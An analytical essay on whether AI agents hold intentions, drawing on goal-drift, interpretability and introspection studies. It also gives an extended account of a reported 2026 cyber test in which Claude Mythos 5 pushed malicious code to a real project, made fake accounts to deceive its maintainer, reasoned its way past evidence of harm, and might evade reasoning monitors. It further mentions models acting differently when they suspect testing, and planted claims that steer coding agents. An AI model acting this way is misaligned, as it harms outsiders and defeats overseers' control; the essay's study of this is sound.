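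A defender of self-direction can answer that a standard given to an agent covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, and that an agent with its own standard could revise that standard too. None of these experiments included such an agent. It would also need something to guide the revision, and the same doubts would apply to that guide.

### When the further standard fails

ARTUE's rules, like its original goal, can fail when conditions change. According to *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011), ARTUE cannot respond properly to a new situation that its rules don't cover. If a new kind of emergency arises, it may detect that something is wrong but have no rule for what to do instead.

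If an agent learns the standard from experience, the standard can misgeneralise too. The CoinRun agent had two parts, one that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies, and that the critic associated reward with a location. An agent that used this critic's estimates to decide whether to go back for the coin would probably have chosen badly. Both parts had learned from levels where the coin was always in the same place, so neither could reliably correct the other.

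### Asking the person who set the goal

Step 2 also leaves out other people. If the robot reports what it has found, the dispatcher can notice that a delivery is pointless. Powell and colleagues built a version of ARTUE that starts without rules for choosing goals and asks an expert instead. The less a situation resembles those the system has seen, the more likely the system is to ask. The expert can also review its choices after each trial and correct them.

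A program acted as the expert in their experiments. The agent reached 90 per cent of the best possible performance after five trials in a submarine hunt and after 15 in the storm scenario. It asked roughly 11 questions in the storm scenario, 90 per cent of them in the first ten trials, and roughly 27 in the submarine hunt, spread more evenly.

Asking questions worked much less well when the expert answered them but never volunteered a correction. The agent sometimes made a wrong assumption early on that its later questions couldn't correct, which could cause a catastrophic failure. An agent asks when it is unsure, so someone else has to watch for the mistakes it is confident about.

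For the delivery robot, asking the dispatcher is usually better. A message takes seconds, and the dispatcher may know something the robot doesn't, for example that the landlord still wants the signs. The case for self-direction is stronger for a ship out of radio contact, or for an agent that meets too many surprises for anyone to answer all its questions.

### Better by whose standard?

An agent that notices its goal is bad and adopts one that is better by its own standard may leave the person who gave it the original goal worse off. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues put language models in charge of the queue in a simulated emergency room and told them to see insured patients before uninsured ones. Patient deaths and messages from the administration put pressure on the models to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues counted every step in that direction as drift.

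A hospital owner who wrote the instruction would agree with them, but many doctors would say that the agent was right to depart from it. The score doesn't distinguish an agent that has lost its goal from one that has rejected it for a good reason. Applying pressure in the opposite direction can provide some evidence. Arike and colleagues' models drifted from profit towards lower emissions and also from lower emissions towards profit, which suggests that they were giving way to whoever was complaining rather than acting on a view about which goal was better.

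Some agents are more selective. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy or security. When pressure appealed to one of these values, the agents broke their instructions more often over time, GPT-5 mini most of all. This looks a little more like judging a goal by a further standard, though Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

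Attackers can exploit an agent that will give up a goal for a good reason. Someone who wants a coding agent to ignore its owner's instructions could plant claims in the code that security requires it. The agent therefore has to be able to recognise bad reasons, including those written to look good.

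## Whether today's AI systems act on intentions of their own

A language model can write "I intend to fix the bug first" without intending anything, because it has learned from many texts in which people state their intentions. To find out whether it has the intention, we have to look at what it does and, where possible, at what happens inside it. We also have to ask about planning, commitment and ownership separately, because a model might plan a sentence ahead and then abandon the plan, or stick to a plan that serves somebody else's goal.

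### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, writes a rhyming couplet, it often chooses the rhyme before it reaches the last word of the second line. Because a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, it could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

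To trace this choice, they trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation using units called features, which are easier to interpret and often correspond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

The features might have been active without affecting the line, so the researchers changed them. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green" but no longer rhymed. Swapping "rabbit" for "green" changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. They also planted words in a random sample of 25 poems, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that Haiku ended the line with the planted word 70 per cent of the time.

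This resembles a small plan in Bratman's sense, since the end comes first and Haiku chooses the other words to lead up to it. But Haiku had two candidate words active at once. Nobody can consistently intend to end the same line with both "rabbit" and "habit", so at the line break the features look more like options under consideration than a settled intention. The plan also lasts for fewer than ten words. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

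Smaller models may not plan rhymes this way. Jacopin tried similar interventions on four open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Changing the features at the line break didn't affect the rhyme, and only interventions right before the rhyming word worked. When the models composed the whole line after a change at the line break, the planted word was the first word in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. In a final test, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

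Jacopin doesn't regard this as a refutation, because the models are far smaller than Haiku and the search for features could miss a plan stored in another form. Two other studies suggest that model size matters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal activity. In larger models, predictions from the line break were more accurate relative to predictions from the start of the new line. However, a classifier can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

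Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that larger Qwen-3 models were better at planning in general but planned little when writing couplets. Qwen-3 models with 8 billion parameters still matched at least the vowel of the rhyme in over 70 per cent of cases. A good rhyme is therefore weak evidence that a model planned it, just as reaching a goal is weak evidence that a system intended to reach it.

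What holds for rhymes may also not hold for other kinds of writing. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) searched small models for other subjects, such as computer code and cooking, where the same method might locate a plan, and found none. These models have separate features for groups of rhyming words, probably because they learned from so much verse, but no similarly separate features for types of code. They may still plan code in ways that the method can't detect.

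### Disowning a word

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from something they meant to say. Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can do the same in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence about a crooked painting and asked for the first word that came to mind, but inserted "bread" as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

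Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change. He planted the pattern of activity that stands for "bread" in the model's processing *before* the inserted word, as if it had already been thinking about bread. The model accepted the word as its own more often, and made up a reason for having chosen it. Planting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, so interference alone doesn't explain the change.

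The model's answer therefore depended partly on its own earlier activity, not only on how odd the word looked in the text. This is some evidence that what it was about to say is linked to what it later claims to have meant. But the link may not involve an intention. If someone says "salt", the word "pepper" may come to mind without the listener intending to say it. A model that checks whether its earlier activity favoured a word would produce Lindsey's results even if that activity was only an association and not a decision.

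The model also claimed a choice it had never made as its own. People did the same in a Swedish experiment published in 2005. Researchers secretly swapped the photograph a person had picked for another one, and many participants then explained why they had picked the replacement. Nobody takes this to mean that people never intend anything, but such mistakes do mean that we can't establish what a model intended by asking it. Models' awareness of their own states is also unreliable. In a related experiment in the same paper, Opus 4.1 detected and named a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the best settings.

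Acknowledging an earlier word as one's own is also very different from commitment as Bratman described it. To study that kind of commitment, we need agents that work for hours.

### Agents with nothing to do

In 2025, Stefan Szeider ran six models as agents, three times each, without giving them a task, and found three patterns in what they did. Some models showed the same pattern every time. They may only have been repeating what their training made likely, so this consistency doesn't show that they were doing what they wanted.

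These explanations don't exclude each other, because a goal that comes from training could still belong to a model, just as an inherited wish can belong to a person. The important question is whether the behaviour serves a goal at all. Psychologists test this in rats by making the outcome worthless. We could do the same with a model that always writes software when left alone, by telling it that nobody can ever run the programs and that it won't remember them. If it kept writing them unchanged, that would look like a habit, but if it turned to something else, it had probably been writing them for a purpose.

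We have only scattered evidence of this kind. Nachkov and colleagues' small agent kept setting itself exercises it had already finished. This looks like a habit, but the agent had no record of finishing them. One of Cloos and colleagues' island agents cancelled its own juggling record because it no longer believed the catches were real. The record mattered to that agent only if it was true, so the juggling wasn't just a routine.

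These agents also had no real chance to do nothing, because a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that most current agents are good at deciding how to act once something has set them going, but don't decide for themselves whether to act at all, which Ferreira calls the activation problem. For example, a personal assistant that notices a warning from work, a health alert and a burst of family messages has to judge which, if any, is worth an interruption, whereas an agent that always has to produce something never makes that judgment.

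### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what new models could do in a cyberattack. In a July 2026 exercise, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

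In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the designers had intended, which made the flag very difficult or perhaps impossible to get within the rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 looked for a software project that it thought one of the machines on the network relied on, and found one whose developers had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

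Anscombe's case of the poisoned water suggests how to tell whether Mythos 5 intended to attack the project. A murderer who pumps the water to kill the household will look for another way if the first one fails, while a hired man who pumps only for his wages will not. Mythos 5 behaved like the murderer, solving one problem after another to get malicious code into the project as a means to the flag. It got past the website's sign-up checks and created fake accounts to help get the code accepted.

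The counterfactual tests of intention probably give the same result. If the code had already been in the project, Mythos 5 would not have needed the fake accounts. If somebody had handed it the flag, it presumably would not have needed the attack. Deceiving the maintainer was also a means, because the plan worked only if the maintainer believed the accounts were real. Damage to other users of the project would not have brought the model closer to the flag, so it would have been a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car when Bob burned down his garage.

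This assumes that Mythos 5 knew what it was attacking. A man who shoots at what he thinks is a shop dummy doesn't intend to shoot a person. During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute first disclosed the incident, its researchers weren't sure at what point the model had understood that its actions were real.

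### What did the model believe?

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out. An agent on a long task can't keep its whole history in view, so it periodically replaces that history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

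With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section with instructions not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

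Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and in 90 per cent of its answers Mythos 5 treated the file as a sign that the maintainer was part of the exercise, although many human programmers keep such files. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so this route had to be allowed. This argument is circular, and if the instructions had ruled out the intended route, the exercise may not have been solvable.

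Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured letting the attack go ahead. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training has favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish the task, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

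An older finding fits this explanation. *What's the plan?* (2026) notes that when researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes out reasoning that leads to that answer, so it must have been entertaining the answer before it began to reason. Perhaps Mythos 5 had likewise settled on the attack before considering whether it was acceptable.

If so, it was committed in a way that Bratman would not recommend. His traveller is right to stop considering the limousine once his plans rule it out, but a plan should narrow the options he considers without changing how he treats evidence. If his plan to fly made him disbelieve the departures board, he would be more like the blindly committed robot at the locked door.

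Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention assumes that an agent uses one set of beliefs both to act and to answer questions. The 16 additions changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions, so perhaps it has no single belief about the maintainer. This difference can't be explained by the model ignoring the summary when it acted, since the summary's instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The information about a real person was in the same summary but, for unknown reasons, had much less effect on its actions than the direct order.

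People are inconsistent too. A smoker may sincerely say he ought to quit and then light a cigarette, and we don't conclude he lit it unintentionally. If Mythos 5 is like the smoker, it intended to attack a real person and knew in some sense that it shouldn't. If it had convinced itself that the maintainer was a character, it intended to attack a character, though it had no good reason to believe the maintainer was one. Courts and parents seldom excuse people who deliberately avoid noticing what they are doing.

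### When nothing but an obstacle stops it

To see how common this conduct is, the institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which they could attack an outsider. These are the results, with the main reason that each model gave in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
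|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. A model's reason for stopping is better evidence of its intentions than the fact that it stopped. An agent that gives up because it can't find a way in might well go ahead if it had one, while an agent that gives up because it thinks the attack is wrong has dropped the plan itself.

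The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret because these models suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite problem. It stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

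These results depend heavily on the models' written reasoning, which can mislead in both directions. Anthropic separately analysed another incident in which its monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made it sound legitimate. A monitor that checks an agent's reasoning for bad intentions will miss them if the agent has first persuaded itself that its intentions are good.

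### Whose goal was it?

Mythos 5 chose the attack, but the institute set the goal of getting the flag. The institute's researchers think a drive to complete the assigned task probably biased the model's reasoning. Anthropic came to a similar view of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how early versions of that model, asked to delete some files without a tool for deleting them, emptied the files instead. The model went ahead even though a pattern of internal activity that researchers associate with guilt had appeared. Anthropic was fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to do the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

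In Castelfranchi's terms, the agent had executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, and used it very badly. Chai and Railton warn that this kind of autonomy brings its own risks, because a user who lets an agent choose the means gives up some control over what it does. The July test shows how much harm an agent could do without any goal beyond the one in its instructions.

But the task doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. Many human security testers would have reported that the exercise seemed impossible. Mythos 5's instructions didn't tell it to get the flag by any means, so the model itself determined how far it would go. If training has given it a general drive to finish whatever it starts, that drive is a better candidate for a goal of its own than the flag is, because it persists across tasks and can lead the model to act against the people who set them.

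The tests of ownership give different results for this drive. It passes the test of location because it is in the model, but fails the test of origin because it came from training, as people's drives also fail that test. To apply the test of endorsement, we would have to know whether the model approves of the drive and could give it up for a good reason. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack directly, it often condemned the attack. If we can take those answers as its considered view, the model seems more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than his willing one. But the same training shaped both its answers and its conduct, and there is no obvious reason to treat one as the real model and the other as a lapse.

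In a post about their work in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. In harmful compliance, the model carries out a user's harmful request. In agentic misalignment, the model, as Anthropic puts it, pursues its own motivations. The July attack doesn't fit neatly into either category, because nobody had asked for anything harmful to outsiders and the only apparent motivation was to do as asked.

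Ferreira would instead classify Mythos 5 as a delegated agent that exceeded its mandate. By this definition, an agent is delegated if someone has authorised it to act and can withdraw that authorisation, and autonomous otherwise, wherever its goals came from. This is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't establish whose goal the agent is pursuing. If the dispatcher's firm went bankrupt and nobody took over its contracts, its delivery robot would become autonomous without any change to its program.

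Scores for how agent-like a system is don't settle the question either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups the existing measures under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. An agent could do well on all five while pursuing only goals that others give it. OpenAI's definition, which the paper quotes, even makes acting for others part of being an agent, since it describes agents as systems that accomplish tasks "on your behalf".

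### Real intentions, a character's, or a way of speaking

Philosophers and AI researchers describe cases like this in three main ways.

Some hold a functional view, on which an intention is any state that settles what an agent will do, leads it to look for means, and keeps it from reconsidering at every step. The state can be in a brain, a neural network or a file of notes. On this view, Mythos 5 had intentions during the attack, because it settled on a route, solved the problems the route raised and kept to it despite contrary evidence. Haiku had at most the beginnings of an intention.

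The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is a problem for the functional view, because on that view beliefs also have a role, which includes guiding action. Its defenders can say that the model has disorderly intentions, as people often do. Anyone who thinks intending requires consciousness will reject the view altogether, and no experiment on the model's behavior can change their mind.

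Others, including Murray Shanahan and colleagues in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), say that the model plays a character. An actor who vows revenge on stage doesn't intend to kill anyone, although his character does. Similarly, a model trained on human writing can produce the words and deeds of someone who has intentions. This could explain the July experiments. A direct question about right and wrong prompts the model to play a conscientious assistant, while a half-finished hacking exercise prompts it to play a determined hacker, and there is no reason to expect the two characters to agree.

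But an actor has intentions of his own, separate from the character's. He means to give a good performance, and he knows that the sword is blunt. If there is nobody behind the model's character, the comparison shows only what the model is not doing. The character's plans could still do harm, because the code that Mythos 5 submitted was real. The rhyme features belong to the network itself, which would need some way to plan a rhyme whichever poet it was playing.

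A third group regards talk of a model's intentions as only a useful way to predict its behavior. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, although Dennett thought the patterns it picks out are real. The July experiments show that even on this view we can't ascribe whatever intentions we like. Someone who inferred from Mythos 5's answers that it wanted to avoid harming real people would have mispredicted its conduct in every run with 16 additions, whereas assuming that it wanted to finish the task would have given the right prediction.

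That prediction worked without anyone finding the intention inside the model, which fits the third view. The functional view also requires a state that we could find and change, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the planned rhyme. We could look for a feature that represents "this person is real" and strengthen it while the model is preparing an attack. If the attack stopped, the model would have had the belief all along, but too weakly to affect what it did. If only its answers changed and it kept attacking, then its answers and its actions would depend on different states, and we would learn little about its intentions by asking.
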